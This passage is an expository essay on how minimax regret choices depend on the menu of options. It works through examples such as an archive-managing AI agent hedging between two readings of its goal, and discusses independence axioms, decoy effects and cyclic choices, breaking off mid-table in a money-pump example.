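# Menu dependence of minimax regret and agents whose options change

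## How an option that is never chosen can change a minimax regret choice

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between options when the result depends on something to which nobody can assign credible probabilities. The chooser works out how far each option could fall short of the best one available, then picks the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the rule in 1951. Public planners call it "least worst regret", and Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, mention its use in siting facilities, managing waste and building flood defences. The economist Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, applies it to choosing between treatments using evidence from limited trials.

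An option's shortfall is measured against the best available option, so adding an option can change it. Adding an option that is never chosen can therefore reverse the choice between two existing options, which is called menu dependence. This matters for AI agents because an agent may use minimax regret to hedge between possible interpretations of its goal, and its options may change as it works.

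### An agent with two readings of one goal

Suppose an AI agent looks after a digital archive under the instruction "keep the archive useful". When the developers wrote the instruction, the agent's model of the archive had a single quantity for usefulness. A later, better model replaced that quantity with two others, the number of documents the archive keeps and the time a reader needs to find one. The instruction could now mean goal 1, keeping documents, or goal 2, making them fast to find, and some plans serve one goal at the expense of the other.

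Goals 1 and 2 are candidate goals, which are utility functions that the agent thinks may be the right reading of its goal. Each assigns a number to every outcome. The agent can bet on one of them, or it can choose an option that does tolerably well under both (goal hedging).

In decision theory, the uncertainty is usually about the state of the world, such as whether it will rain. Here, candidate goals take the place of states, and the arithmetic is the same. With states, a single utility function scores every outcome, so a shortfall of three points is as bad in rain as in sunshine. Two candidate goals, however, have no common unit until somebody decides how many kept documents are worth a second of search time. The example below assumes that somebody has settled this exchange rate.

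### Menu, benchmark and regret

The menu is the set of options on offer in a decision. The feasible set contains the options the agent can still take now, and the comparison set contains the options the agent measures regret against. In a one-off choice, all three are the same set. They need separate names because an agent could measure regret against a larger set than the feasible one, or against a set it holds fixed.

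For one candidate goal, the benchmark is the highest value that any option in the comparison set reaches. Write $u_i(x)$ for the value of option $x$ under candidate goal $i$, and $C$ for the comparison set:

$$B_i(C) = \max_{x \in C} u_i(x)$$

The regret of an option under a candidate goal is the benchmark minus the option's own value:

$$R_i(a, C) = B_i(C) - u_i(a)$$

Minimax regret picks, from the menu $M$, the option whose largest regret over all candidate goals is smallest:

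$$\min_{a \in M} \; \max_i \; R_i(a, C)$$

Regret, as defined here, is a difference between numbers in a table and involves no feeling. The archive agent can compute its regrets before it acts, even though it may never learn which reading was right. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), gives the same formula but calls the quantity "loss". He thought "regret" was too charged with emotion and likely to suggest that people always find out afterwards how much they lost by their choice.

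### The reversal, worked through

Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, shows the effect with a table of three options. The table's two columns are states of the world, which we replace with the archive's two candidate goals. Zero is the value of the archive as it is today. Option f is a modest plan that adds some new documents and some new indexing, and it is worth 2 under either goal. Option g is an acquisition drive, worth 4 under goal 1 and 1 under goal 2. Option h throws out rarely read material and puts the rest on a very fast index, and it is worth −1 under goal 1 and 5 under goal 2.

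| Option | Value (goal 1, goal 2) | Regrets when the menu is f, g | Largest | Regrets when the menu is f, g, h | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 2, 2 | 2, 0 | 2 | 2, 3 | 3 |
| g | 4, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 4 | 4 |
| h | −1, 5 | | | 5, 0 | 5 |

When f and g are the only options, the benchmark is 4 under goal 1, set by g, and 2 under goal 2, set by f. Option f falls short by at most 2 and g by at most 1, so the rule picks g.

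Now h becomes available. Nothing about f or g has changed, and the benchmark for goal 1 is still 4. The benchmark for goal 2 rises from 2 to 5, which adds 3 to the goal 2 regret of both older options. The largest regrets are now 3 for f, 4 for g and 5 for h. Adding h therefore changes the rule's choice from g to f, even though h has the worst score of the three.

Adding h raises the regret of both f and g under goal 2 by the same 3 points, but it changes the choice from g to f because it changes which goal produces f's largest regret. On the small menu, f's largest regret is 2, under goal 1 (documents), and g's is 1, under goal 2 (speed). On the large menu, both options have their largest regret under goal 2, where f is better by one point, so g's two-point lead under goal 1 no longer affects the comparison. Not every added option has this effect, and much depends on whether it raises a benchmark.

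The result looks even stranger when compared with the pairwise choices. Between g and h, the largest regrets are 4 and 5, so the agent chooses g. Between f and h, both are 3, so the options tie. Option g therefore beats each of the others in pairwise comparisons, but the agent chooses f from all three even though f beats neither.

The example assumes that the agent must choose one option outright. If it may choose at random, it can use a lottery with a 60% chance of g and a 40% chance of h. This lottery has an expected value of 2 under goal 1 and 2.6 under goal 2, which is at least as good as f under both goals and better under one. The agent would then randomise between g and h and never choose f, so h would no longer be an unchosen option. With different numbers, the effect can still occur when randomising is allowed. Savage, whose version of the rule always allows such mixtures, showed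 that adding an act that receives no weight can shift the choice from one old act to another.

### Why maximin and the weighted average do not reverse

Under two other rules, adding an option that is not chosen never changes the choice. Maximin picks the option whose lowest value over all candidate goals is highest. In the same table, the lowest values are 2 for f, 1 for g and −1 for h, so maximin picks f with or without h on the menu. The equally weighted average, which treats the two candidate goals as equally likely, is 2 for f, 2.5 for g and 2 for h, so this rule picks g from both menus.

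Each of these rules scores an option using only that option's own values, so adding or removing a lower-scoring option cannot change the order of the rest. Under minimax regret, an option's score also depends on the benchmarks, which other options set.

Menu dependence requires both a benchmark that the menu sets and a maximum over candidate goals. If the agent averages regrets instead of taking the largest, the reversal disappears. With only f and g on the menu, their average regrets are 1 and 0.5. Adding h raises these to 2.5 and 2, and h's own average is 2.5, so g is chosen both times. Anderson and Zachary show this more generally for costs. Minimising expected regret is the same as minimising expected cost, because the benchmark subtracts the same amount from every option and so cancels out of the comparison. It does not cancel when options are compared only by their largest regret, since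 a higher benchmark under one goal can change which goal gives an option its largest regret.

Maximin's choice does not change when an option that is never chosen is added, but it can change when a utility function's zero point moves. Adding a constant to a utility function moves its zero point without changing how it ranks the options or the margins between them. If we add 3 to every value under goal 2, as if its scale had started from a slower archive, option f becomes (2, 5), g becomes (4, 4) and h becomes (−1, 8). Maximin now picks g instead of f. The regrets stay the same, because the constant is added to both the benchmark and the option's value. Ranking the options by their average also gives the same result as before, since every option's average rises by 1.5 points.

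This matters for an agent with two candidate goals, because the goals "documents kept" and "speed of finding them" don't determine which level of one corresponds to which level of the other. Anderson and Zachary describe the same problem in energy planning. A future in which Britain heats its homes with hydrogen might carry large infrastructure costs whatever the planner decides about power stations. Under a rule that minimises the largest total cost, that future alone could determine the choice of generating capacity. Regret counts only the part of the cost that the decision affects. They also compared the two rules on random problems with three decisions and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost uniformly between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.329 under minimax regret and 0.343 under the rule that minimises the largest cost. This advantage is small, and the averages depend on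 scenario probabilities that neither rule uses.

All three rules still depend on the choice of unit. Doubling the values under goal 2 changes f to (2, 4) and g to (4, 2). f and g then tie under minimax regret, maximin and the equal average.

Minimax regret is equivalent to maximin after the agent moves each goal's zero point to that goal's benchmark. If every benchmark is already zero, an option's regret under each goal is its value with the sign reversed, so minimax regret and maximin pick the same option. The benchmark for goal 2 is 2 on the small menu and 5 on the large menu, so the menu determines the zero point, which would otherwise be arbitrary.

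### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The condition that minimax regret breaks is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. In words, adding or removing an option that the agent does not choose leaves the choice among the others unchanged. The exact statement is easiest in terms of removal. Let $c(M)$ be the set of options that a rule permits from menu $M$, usually one option and more than one when there are ties. Then IIA requires:

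$$\text{if } a \in N \subseteq M \text{ and } a \in c(M), \text{ then } a \in c(N)$$

An option that the rule permits from a menu must stay permitted when other options are removed. Economists also call this requirement Chernoff's condition, after the statistician Herman Chernoff, or property alpha, the name the economist Amartya Sen gave it. The archive agent violates it by choosing f from f, g and h, but g when h is removed. The condition also means that if the agent chooses g from f and g, adding h may leave the choice at g or change it to h, but may not change it to f.

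The independence axiom of expected utility theory has a confusingly similar name, but it concerns lotteries, not adding or removing options. For a rule that chooses from menus, it requires the choice to stay the same if every option is changed so that, with the same fixed probability, the agent gets outcome $c$ whatever it picked. Minimax regret satisfies this axiom, but maximin does not.

We can use option h to show both facts. Let the agent choose between f and g, and let a fair coin then decide whether the agent carries out its choice or carries out h instead. The agent cannot select h directly. Choosing f now has an expected value of 0.5 under goal 1 and 3.5 under goal 2, while choosing g has 1.5 and 3. The lowest values are 0.5 for f and 1.5 for g, so the coin makes maximin switch from f to g, even though it affects both options in the same way. The largest regrets are 1 for f and 0.5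 for g, half of what they were without the coin, so minimax regret still chooses g. In general, if the chosen option takes effect with probability $p$ and the outcome is $c$ otherwise, every benchmark and every value changes by the same rule, so $c$ cancels when we subtract them and each regret is $p$ times its old size.

So adding h to the menu changes what minimax regret chooses, and introducing h through a lottery changes what maximin chooses. The weighted average's choice doesn't change in either case, but an agent that uses it has to assign a probability to each reading of its goal. Goal hedging with either of the other rules was a way to avoid that.

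### Savage's proposal

Savage arrived at minimax regret while reviewing a book by Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory. Wald had proposed that a statistician without probabilities should minimise the largest possible loss. He defined loss as negative income, which makes his rule maximin. According to Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, Savage's 1951 review redefined loss as the difference between the most one could earn in a given state and what the chosen act earns there. Savage took little credit for the change. Wald had treated problems in which the best attainable income is zero in every state as typical, and in those problems the two definitions agree. Savage had thought the idea was Wald's until Wald said it was not.

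Savage turned to minimax regret because of a defect in maximin that he thought fatal for statistics. In his 1951 review, which Manski quotes, he called Wald's form of the rule "ultra-pessimistic" and objected that it could make evidence worthless. *The Foundations of Statistics* illustrates this with a ladder that may be defective. Replacing the ladder has a payoff of −1 in either case. Using it has a payoff of −10 if it is defective and 1 if it is sound. Suppose a free test passes every sound ladder and wrongly passes one defective ladder in a hundred. Using the ladder only if it passes has an expected payoff of −1.09 if it is defective and 1 if it is sound. Maximin therefore favors replacing the ladder whatever the test result, because that guarantees −1. Under minimax regret, following the test is better because its largest regret is 0.09, against 2 for always replacing the ladder.

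People noticed almost at once that minimax regret violates IIA. Giocoli reports that Savage's review already discussed the case in which adding an act changes the choice even though the added act is not chosen. In the same year, Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared decision rules by the axioms they satisfy. Chernoff published his objection to minimax regret in 1954, but a discussion paper of his was circulating by 1951. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) reports that the economist Leonid Hurwicz cited Chernoff's paper that year as the source of the axioms for a rule of his own.

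Savage gave two examples of the effect that suggest opposite judgments of it. In the first, a customer asks for duck instead of chicken because the butcher also has geese, which is absurd. In the second, a banquet committee is about to agree on chicken, learns that goose is also available, and compromises on duck, which nobody would find strange. The archive agent is a single chooser like the customer, but it is trying to satisfy two conflicting goals, much as a committee tries to satisfy members who disagree, so the examples leave open whether the agent makes a mistake when it moves from g to f after h appears.

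## Which added options change the choice and which do not

Adding option h switched the archive agent's choice from g to f by raising the benchmark for goal 2 from 2 to 5. An added option can affect the comparison of f and g only by raising a benchmark, because an option's regret depends on the rest of the menu only through the benchmarks. If two menus have the same benchmarks, any option on both menus has the same regrets on both. To compare f and g, all the agent needs to know about the rest of the menu is the highest value available under each of the two goals.

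### When a higher benchmark changes the choice

An added option raises a benchmark only if it beats every existing option under at least one goal. Suppose the archive agent finds a plan worth 2.5 under goal 1 and 1.5 under goal 2. Neither f nor g is better than this plan under both goals, but g is better under goal 1, where it is worth 4, and f is better under goal 2, where it is worth 2. The benchmarks therefore stay at 4 and 2, and the agent still picks g. If the plan were instead worth 3.5 under goal 1 and 1.5 under goal 2, its regret would be only 0.5 under each goal, so the agent would choose it even though it is not the best under either goal. g would still rank above f because the benchmarks would not change.

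Raising a benchmark does not always reverse the choice. If the benchmark for goal 2 rises to $t$, the largest regret of f is the larger of 2 and $t-2$, while the largest regret of g is $t-1$. Option f is chosen only when $t$ is above 3, so an unchosen plan worth 2.8 under goal 2 would leave g as the choice.

The effect of an added option also depends on the goal under which it is outstanding. Adding a plan that is outstanding only under goal 1 cannot move the agent from g to f, because f already has the larger regret under that goal. In general, raising the benchmark for one goal can move the choice between two existing options only towards the one that is better under that goal. The higher benchmark makes that goal more likely to produce both options' largest regrets, and the better option has the smaller regret under it.

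The agent must also reject the added option. An option that raised every benchmark would be the best under every goal, so it would have no regret and the agent would choose it. The agent rejects option h because it falls 5 points short of the best option under goal 1. If h had been worth 2 there instead of −1, its largest regret would have been 2 and the agent would have chosen it. An added option that reverses the choice without being chosen is therefore always better than every other option under one goal and well below the best under another.

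In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, Halpern and Leung (2018) describe a baker's robot that falls down some stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. The robot knows that it has broken either one or ten, and the client will tolerate one broken cake but not ten. It can continue, go back for new cakes, or open the container and check, which is reliable but expensive. The example then adds a fourth option, with twice the gains and losses of continuing.

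| Option | Value (1 broken, 10 broken) | Largest regret, three options | Largest regret, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000, −10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0, 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Check | 5,001, −4,999 | 4,999 | 14,999 |
| New option | 20,000, −20,000 | | 20,000 |

With three options, the robot checks. Adding a gamble as a fourth option doubles the benchmark in the state where one cake is broken, which adds 10,000 to the regret of each older option in that state. The robot then continues without checking, although it does not take the gamble.

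Removing an option can change how the others rank only if it alone gave the best payoff in some case. Galeazzi and Marti (2023), in *Choice Structures in Games*, describe a player, Ida, with four actions whose payoffs depend on whether her opponent plays left or right. Action u pays 5 or 0, m pays 3 or 0, c pays 1 or 3, and d pays 1 or 2. Ida thinks the chance of right is between 25% and 100%, and she minimises her largest expected regret over that range. Actions u, m and c tie at 3. Without u, the best payoff against left falls from 5 to 3, and the largest expected regret is 3 for m but only 1.5 for c, so Ida picks c. Removing d would change nothing, because c pays at least as much as d in both cases. Galeazzi and Marti point out that no single preference order can represent these choices. Ida can rank the actions on any one menu, but m and c tie when u is available, and c ranks higher when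 it is not.

### Independence of never strictly optimal alternatives

Economists turn this property into an axiom, the independence of never strictly optimal alternatives (INA). An option $x$ is never strictly optimal relative to a menu $M$ if, under every goal, some option on $M$ is at least as good as $x$. Write $a \succsim_M b$ when $a$ ranks at least as high as $b$ on menu $M$. INA then requires:

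$$\text{if } u_i(x) \le B_i(M) \text{ for every goal } i, \text{ then } a \succsim_M b \iff a \succsim_{M \cup \{x\}} b$$

INA is weaker than IIA. It keeps the ranking of the other options fixed only when an added option leaves the benchmarks unchanged, while IIA keeps the choice among them fixed whenever the added option is not chosen.

*Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) traces the axiom to Milnor, who called it "Special Row Adjunction" because each option is a row in a table. Puppe and Schlag prefer the term "never-uniquely-best" alternatives, since an option that ties for best is also harmless. The axiom is central to the theory of choice under anticipated regret in Hayashi's *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (2008). In the work on dynamic choice that supplied options f, g and h, Hayashi justifies the axiom by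 the meaning of regret. A chooser who worries about having been wrong compares the outcome with the best one possible in hindsight, and adding an option that is never the sole best doesn't change that best outcome.

INA alone doesn't lead to minimax regret. Hayashi combines it with three other requirements. The agent never chooses an option if another is better in every state, its choices satisfy the independence axiom, and they do not jump when the values change slightly. Together, these requirements permit any rule that minimises an increasing function of the regrets, provided that scaling all the regrets by the same factor does not change how the function orders them. Expected utility and minimax regret are both such rules, and between them are rules that raise each regret to some power before averaging. With squared regrets and equal weights, f and g score 2 and 0.5 on the small archive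 menu, so the agent picks g. When h is added, f scores 6.5, g scores 8 and h scores 12.5, so the agent picks f. Squaring the regrets produces the same reversal as taking the largest one, because it makes large regrets count more than in proportion to their size.

Stoye (2011), in an article on statistical decisions under ambiguity, gave a set of axioms that single out minimax regret. Most of them are mild. On any one menu, the options have a complete ranking without cycles, jumps or universal ties. An option that is at least as good under every goal ranks at least as high. Options whose value is the same under every goal keep their order on every menu. The other four axioms exclude more rules:

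- Independence, which requires the ranking to survive when a coin toss may replace every option with the same outcome.
- Ambiguity aversion, which requires a lottery between two equally ranked options to rank at least as high as either of them.
- Symmetry, which requires the ranking to stay the same when two goals swap places, so that neither counts as more likely.
- INA.

Minimax regret satisfies all of these axioms, and any way of ranking options that satisfies them all is minimax regret for some utility function. Stoye found that independence is the axiom that selects minimax regret over maximin.

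Puppe and Schlag, following Chernoff, first use independence to make all the benchmarks equal. In the archive example, mixing f and g half and half with an outcome worth 0 under goal 1 and 2 under goal 2 turns f into (1, 2) and g into (2, 1.5). Both benchmarks are now 2, and by independence the order of f and g is unchanged. By INA, adding any option whose values are at most 2 also leaves that order unchanged, because no such option can raise a benchmark. Milnor's proof for maximin then applies. It adds options and uses symmetry to show that only the set of values an option takes can matter, not which goal each value belongs to. Further steps show that only the highest and lowest values matter, and ambiguity aversion leaves only the lowest. The lowest value is 1 for f and 1.5 for g, so g ranks higher, as it did under minimax regret before the mixing.

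The symmetry step is the hardest to justify for an agent with several candidate goals. It treats a value of 2 under goal 1 as interchangeable with a value of 2 under goal 2, which assumes a common scale. Puppe and Schlag show that the theorem fails if the possible values in different states do not overlap. If every value under goal 1 lay below every value under goal 2, a rule that ignored one of the goals could satisfy the same axioms. The theorem therefore supports minimax regret only for an agent that can already compare its goals.

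Without symmetry, the agent can treat some readings of its goal as more plausible than others. Halpern and Leung prove that the remaining axioms, plus a condition that keeps values bounded, describe an agent that gives each of several probability distributions a weight and minimises its largest weighted expected regret. INA still holds for this agent, so rough probabilities do not change which added options can matter. Full menu independence returns if the agent uses a single distribution, because it then maximises expected utility. Conversely, Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats violations of IIA as the observable sign that a chooser is uncertain about the probabilities.

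### Dominated options and the decoy effect

An option is dominated if another option is at least as good under every goal and better under at least one. Adding a dominated option never raises a benchmark, because the option that dominates it is already at least as good under every goal. INA therefore implies that adding a dominated option never changes how minimax regret ranks the others.

Adding a dominated option often changes what people choose, which consumer researchers call the decoy effect. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, describe an experiment in which 106 people could keep $6 or exchange it for a good pen, and 36% took the pen. Another 115 people were also offered a worse pen for the same price. Only 2% took the worse pen, but 46% took the good one. The ten-point difference could easily be chance, since its standard error is between six and seven points. However, Gulko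 and Leung also cite decoy effects in choices of health plans, political candidates and restaurants, and among honeybees and grey jays.

Minimax regret cannot explain this behaviour, so Gulko and Leung propose a rule that can. Maximin safety measures how far each option is above the worst one on the menu, instead of how far it is below the best. The safety of option $a$ under goal $i$ is:

$$S_i(a, M) = u_i(a) - \min_{x \in M} u_i(x)$$

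The rule picks the option whose smallest safety margin, meaning its lead over the worst available option, is largest. In one example, a buyer chooses between a travel camera, worth 4 on safari and 4 at the World Cup, and a sports camera, worth 2 and 6. Each camera is the worse one at one of the events, so both have a smallest margin of 0 and they tie. The vendor then adds an obsolete travel camera worth 3 and 3. The buyer now takes the newer travel camera, because it is never the worst and its smallest margin rises to 1, while the sports camera is still the worst on safari. Under minimax regret, the first two cameras tie with a largest regret of 2, and they still tie after the obsolete one is added.

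The archive agent would be just as easy to influence if it used maximin safety. Options f and g tie, because f is the worst option under goal 1 and g is the worst under goal 2. If a plan worth 0 under goal 1 and 1 under goal 2 is added, f's smallest margin becomes 1 while g's stays at 0, so the agent picks f. If the added plan is instead worth 2 under goal 1 and 0 under goal 2, the agent picks g. Neither plan is better than f or g under either goal. Under minimax regret, the agent would pick g in every case.

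Gulko and Leung obtain maximin safety from Stoye's axioms by replacing INA with its mirror image, under which adding an option that is never the sole worst does not change the ranking. Puppe and Schlag, who use Hayashi's name "maximin joy" for the rule, compare all three rules on a shared list of axioms. Given those axioms, the last two columns of this table are enough to identify each rule.

| Rule | Point of comparison | Added options that never reorder the others | Outcomes that can be mixed into every option without reordering them |
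|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Zero | All | Those worth the same under every goal |
| Minimax regret | Best on the menu | Those never the sole best under any goal | All |
| Maximin safety | Worst on the menu | Those never the sole worst under any goal | All |

Gulko and Leung consider maximin safety about as reasonable as minimax regret, and think the better axiom depends on the person and the problem. Their best case for maximin safety is a group of hunters running from a bear, each of whom only needs to outrun the slowest. That reasoning doesn't apply to the archive agent, because doing better than the worst plan on its list doesn't make the archive more useful under either reading of the instruction.

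### Rescaling the goals over the menu

The protection against dominated options depends on the values staying fixed when the menu changes. Without the exchange rate that the archive example assumed, an agent might put its goals on a common scale by setting the worst option on the menu to 0 and the best to 1 under each goal. If $W_i(M)$ is the lowest value on the menu under goal $i$, the rescaled regret is:

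$$\tilde R_i(a, M) = \frac{B_i(M) - u_i(a)}{B_i(M) - W_i(M)}$$

The menu now enters through two numbers per goal, the best value and the worst. A dominated option cannot change the best value, but it can lower the worst. That widens the range for that goal and shrinks every regret under it. The two useless plans from the previous example show the effect:

| Menu | Rescaled regrets of f | Rescaled regrets of g | Choice |
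|---|---|---|---|
| f, g | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Tie |
| f, g and (0, 1) | 0.5, 0 | 0, 1 | f |
| f, g and (2, 0) | 1, 0 | 0, 0.5 | g |
| f, g and both plans | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 | Tie |

On the small menu, the values under goal 1 run from 2 to 4, so f has a rescaled regret of 1. Adding the plan worth (0, 1) extends that range to 0 to 4, which halves f's regret and leaves g's unchanged. Adding the plan worth (2, 0) does the same for g by extending the range for goal 2. The tie on the small menu occurs whenever an agent has two goals and two options, each better under one goal. Each option then has a rescaled regret of 1 under the goal where it is worse, so the rule ranks them equally.

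Dominated options can also reverse a strict choice. The agent picks f from the menu of f, g and (0, 1). A fourth plan, worth 1 under goal 1 and −4 under goal 2, is worse than both f and g under both goals. Adding it widens the range for goal 2 from 1 point to 6, which lowers g's largest regret from 1 to one sixth, and the agent switches to g. The worse the added plan is under goal 2, the less the differences between the other options under that goal affect the choice.

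The rescaling causes the problem, since it makes other rules menu-dependent too. In the original example, the menu did not affect the choice made by the equally weighted average, but after rescaling the average also picks f when (0, 1) is on the menu and g when (2, 0) is. Maximin then gives the same choices as minimax regret, because every rescaled benchmark is 1 and each regret is 1 minus the rescaled value. Adding dominated options still does not change an agent's choice if the agent takes its units from something other than the current menu.

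### Whether randomising helps

Letting an agent choose by lottery gives it more options but raises no benchmarks, because a lottery's expected value under a goal is an average of the values of the options in it and cannot exceed the best of them. The benchmark analysis therefore applies unchanged.

In the original archive example, randomising removed the clean reversal because the best lottery gave h some probability. The delivery robot's case is similar. With the fourth option available, a lottery that gives checking a two-thirds chance and the new option a one-third chance has a maximum expected regret of about 9,999, slightly below the 10,000 for continuing. The robot would then sometimes take the new option.

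Other additions change the choice while receiving no probability at all. Let option A be worth 10 under goal 1 and 0 under goal 2, and let B be worth 0 and 10. Both benchmarks are 10. If the agent chooses A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, its expected regrets are:

$$R_1 = 10 - 10p, \qquad R_2 = 10 - 10(1-p) = 10p$$

Raising $p$ lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at $p = 0.5$, where both are 5.

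Now add option D, worth −20 under goal 1 and 11 under goal 2. The benchmark for goal 2 rises to 11. Let $q$ be the probability of D, so that B has probability $1-p-q$. The expected regrets become:

$$R_1 = 10 - 10p + 20q, \qquad R_2 = 11 - \bigl(10(1-p-q) + 11q\bigr) = 1 + 10p - q$$

The average of the two regrets is $5.5 + 9.5q$. The larger regret is at least this average, so it is above 5.5 for any lottery that gives D a positive probability. With $q = 0$, the two regrets are equal when $10 - 10p = 1 + 10p$, which gives $p = 0.45$ and a largest regret of 5.5. Adding D therefore moves the best lottery from 50/50 to 45% A and 55% B, although the agent never chooses D.

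Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, explain such solutions by treating the problem as a game in which an opponent, Nature, picks probabilities for the states to maximise the agent's expected regret. If the game has an equilibrium, the minimax regret choice also maximises expected value under Nature's probabilities. Here those probabilities are 50/50 with or without D. They give A and B an expected value of 5 each and D −4.5, which explains why D gets no probability. Since A and B tie, Nature's probabilities do not determine how the agent should divide probability between them. That division must make the two regrets equal, so it depends on the benchmarks.

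A larger change to the benchmark has a larger effect. If D were worth 20 under goal 2 instead of 11, the same calculation would give $p = 0$, so the agent would always choose B and still never choose D.

Halpern and Leung note that an agent may find it difficult to randomise, or may be unable to do so with the exact probabilities the solution requires. The largest regret of 5.5 is also only an average over the lottery. After the draw, the agent carries out either A, with a regret of 11 if goal 2 was the right reading, or B, with a regret of 10 if goal 1 was.

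## The view that menu dependence is a flaw

Critics of minimax regret think the archive agent makes a mistake when it moves from g to f after h appears. Chernoff raised this objection with Savage in 1949, and later described the exchange in *A Conversation with Herman Chernoff* (Bather 1996). Savage believed minimax regret had settled how to choose when no option is best in every state. Chernoff tried the rule on examples and found it could pick option a from the menu a, b, c and d, but option b once d was unavailable. Savage argued for a while that this showed how good his rule was, then agreed that it was wrong.

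Chernoff and Lincoln Moses later made the objection an exercise in their textbook, *Elementary Decision Theory*. In it, a statistician has four strategies, and the numbers are expected losses, so lower is better.

| Strategy | Expected loss (state 1, state 2) | Largest regret, four strategies | Largest regret without s4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 200, 0 | 200 | 80 |
| s2 | 168, 48 | 168 | 48 |
| s3 | 120, 120 | 120 | 120 |
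| s4 | 0, 300 | 300 | |

With all four strategies available, the rule picks s3. The statistician then learns that s4 relies on an illegal action that no other strategy uses. Without s4, the rule picks s2. No lottery over the available strategies has a smaller maximum regret than s3 in the first case or s2 in the second. If state 1 has a 60% chance, all four strategies have an expected loss of 120.

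Savage, who raised the same objection with his example of the butcher's customer, replied that he knew of nobody who claimed that the rule picks the best act. He saw it as a rule of thumb for problems in which people cannot work out what is best. This reply defends a statistician who consults the rule and then uses judgment, but it is a weaker defence of an agent that carries out whatever the rule picks, because that agent's behaviour reverses when its options change, whether or not anyone calls the chosen option best.

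Chernoff's 1954 article, *Rational Selection of Decision Functions*, contains two further objections to minimax regret. The first is that nobody had shown that differences in utility measure regret, which would mean that a drop from 5 to 3 brings as much regret as a drop from 11 to 9. The second is that a tiny advantage in one state can outweigh a large advantage in another.

The complaint about tiny advantages also depends on the menu. When there are only two options, the regret of one is the other's lead over it, so minimax regret picks the option with the largest lead under any goal. A tiny lead can win only if a third option raises a benchmark. Suppose g were worth 1.9 under goal 2 instead of 1. It would then beat f by 2 points under goal 1 and lose by only 0.1 under goal 2. The agent picks g when f and g are the only options. With h on the menu, the largest regrets are 3 for f and 3.1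 for g, so the agent prefers f to g, giving up 2 points under goal 1 to gain 0.1 under goal 2.

### Why an unchosen option should not matter

To compare f with g, the agent needs to know how good each plan is under each candidate goal, and it would help to know which goal is likely to be right. The arrival of h normally changes neither. If cheaper storage hardware makes a faster index possible, the agent has learned nothing about what its developers meant by "keep the archive useful". Critics conclude that it has no reason to change its mind about f and g. To disagree, a defender has to hold that falling far short of what was possible is bad in itself, apart from how good the result is.

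A new option can be evidence about which goal is right. If h becomes possible because the developers bought expensive indexing software, they probably care about speed. The agent should then take goal 2 more seriously, and moving from g to f may be sensible. Critics can accept this, because IIA assumes that adding an option provides no such evidence. When it does, the agent faces a different decision problem and should reconsider every option.

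However, minimax regret does not respond to such evidence correctly. The agent switches to f whether h came from the developers or from a fall in hardware prices. Suppose the developers instead buy a modest indexing tool that makes possible a plan worth 1 under goal 1 and 2 under goal 2. The purchase still suggests that they care about speed, but the plan raises no benchmark, so the agent stays with g. The agent's choice depends on how good the new plan is under one goal, which may be unrelated to how likely that goal is to be right.

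### The order of elimination

According to Hayashi, Chernoff's underlying worry was that the final choice depends on the order in which the chooser eliminates options. In the original archive example, the agent chooses f if it applies minimax regret once to all three plans, but g if it first strikes out h, which has the largest regret, and then applies the rule to f and g. Under maximin or a weighted average, striking out the lowest-scoring options in rounds never changes the final choice.

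This matters for an agent with a long list of plans, because it will probably discard most of them before it compares the rest carefully. Comparing plans two at a time keeps a third plan from affecting any comparison, but the separate results may be inconsistent with each other.

Suppose the archive's instruction has a third possible reading, goal 3, to keep running costs low. The agent has three plans, x, y and z. Under goals 1, 2 and 3, x is worth (2, 2, 2), y is worth (4, 1, 1) and z is worth (3, 3, 0).

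| Menu | Benchmarks | Largest regrets | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | 4, 2, 2 | x: 2, y: 1 | y |
| y, z | 4, 3, 1 | y: 2, z: 1 | z |
| x, z | 3, 3, 2 | x: 1, z: 2 | x |
| x, y, z | 4, 3, 2 | 2 for each | Tie |

The agent picks y over x, z over y, and x over z. In each pair, the winner is 2 points better under one goal and 1 point worse under the other two, and minimax regret depends only on the largest gap. As Anderson and Zachary note, the rule can produce such cycles when used to compare two decisions at a time.

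An agent that comes across these plans one at a time and keeps the better of each pair would end up with whichever one it found last. If it compares x with y first and then compares the winner with z, it ends up with z. If it starts with y and z, it ends up with x, and if it starts with x and z, it ends up with y. Maximin gives x in every order, because the lowest values are 2 for x, 1 for y and 0 for z. The equally weighted average is 2 for all three plans, so they are equally good by that measure in any order.

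A cycle of this kind requires at least three candidate goals. With two goals, one option beats another in a pairwise comparison exactly when the sum of its values is higher, so the pairwise choices rank options by their equally weighted average. The archive agent's original problem could therefore produce a reversal but not a cycle.

### The money pump

Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) list three penalties for choosing in cycles. The chooser can't tell from pairwise choices what to pick from the whole set, whoever sets the order of comparison can influence the result, and a trader can use the chooser as a money pump. They suggest that none of these is as persuasive as the plain requirement that choices be transitive, meaning that someone who picks y over x and z over y should pick z over x. They quote Luce and Raiffa's remark, in their 1957 textbook, that people who notice such cycles in their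 own behavior admit the inconsistency and revise their choices.

In the money pump, the archive agent plans to carry out x, and a supplier offers to switch it to y for a fee. The fee uses up part of the archive's budget, which lowers the value of the result by 0.1 under every goal. The supplier then offers z for a second fee, which lowers the value by another 0.1, and finally offers x again for a third fee. The values in the table include the fees paid so far.

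| Current plan | Plan on offer | Largest regret if the agent refuses | Largest regret if it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (2, 2, 2) | y (3.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| y (3.9, 0.9, 0.9) | z (2.8, 2.8, −0.2) | 1.9 | 1.1 |
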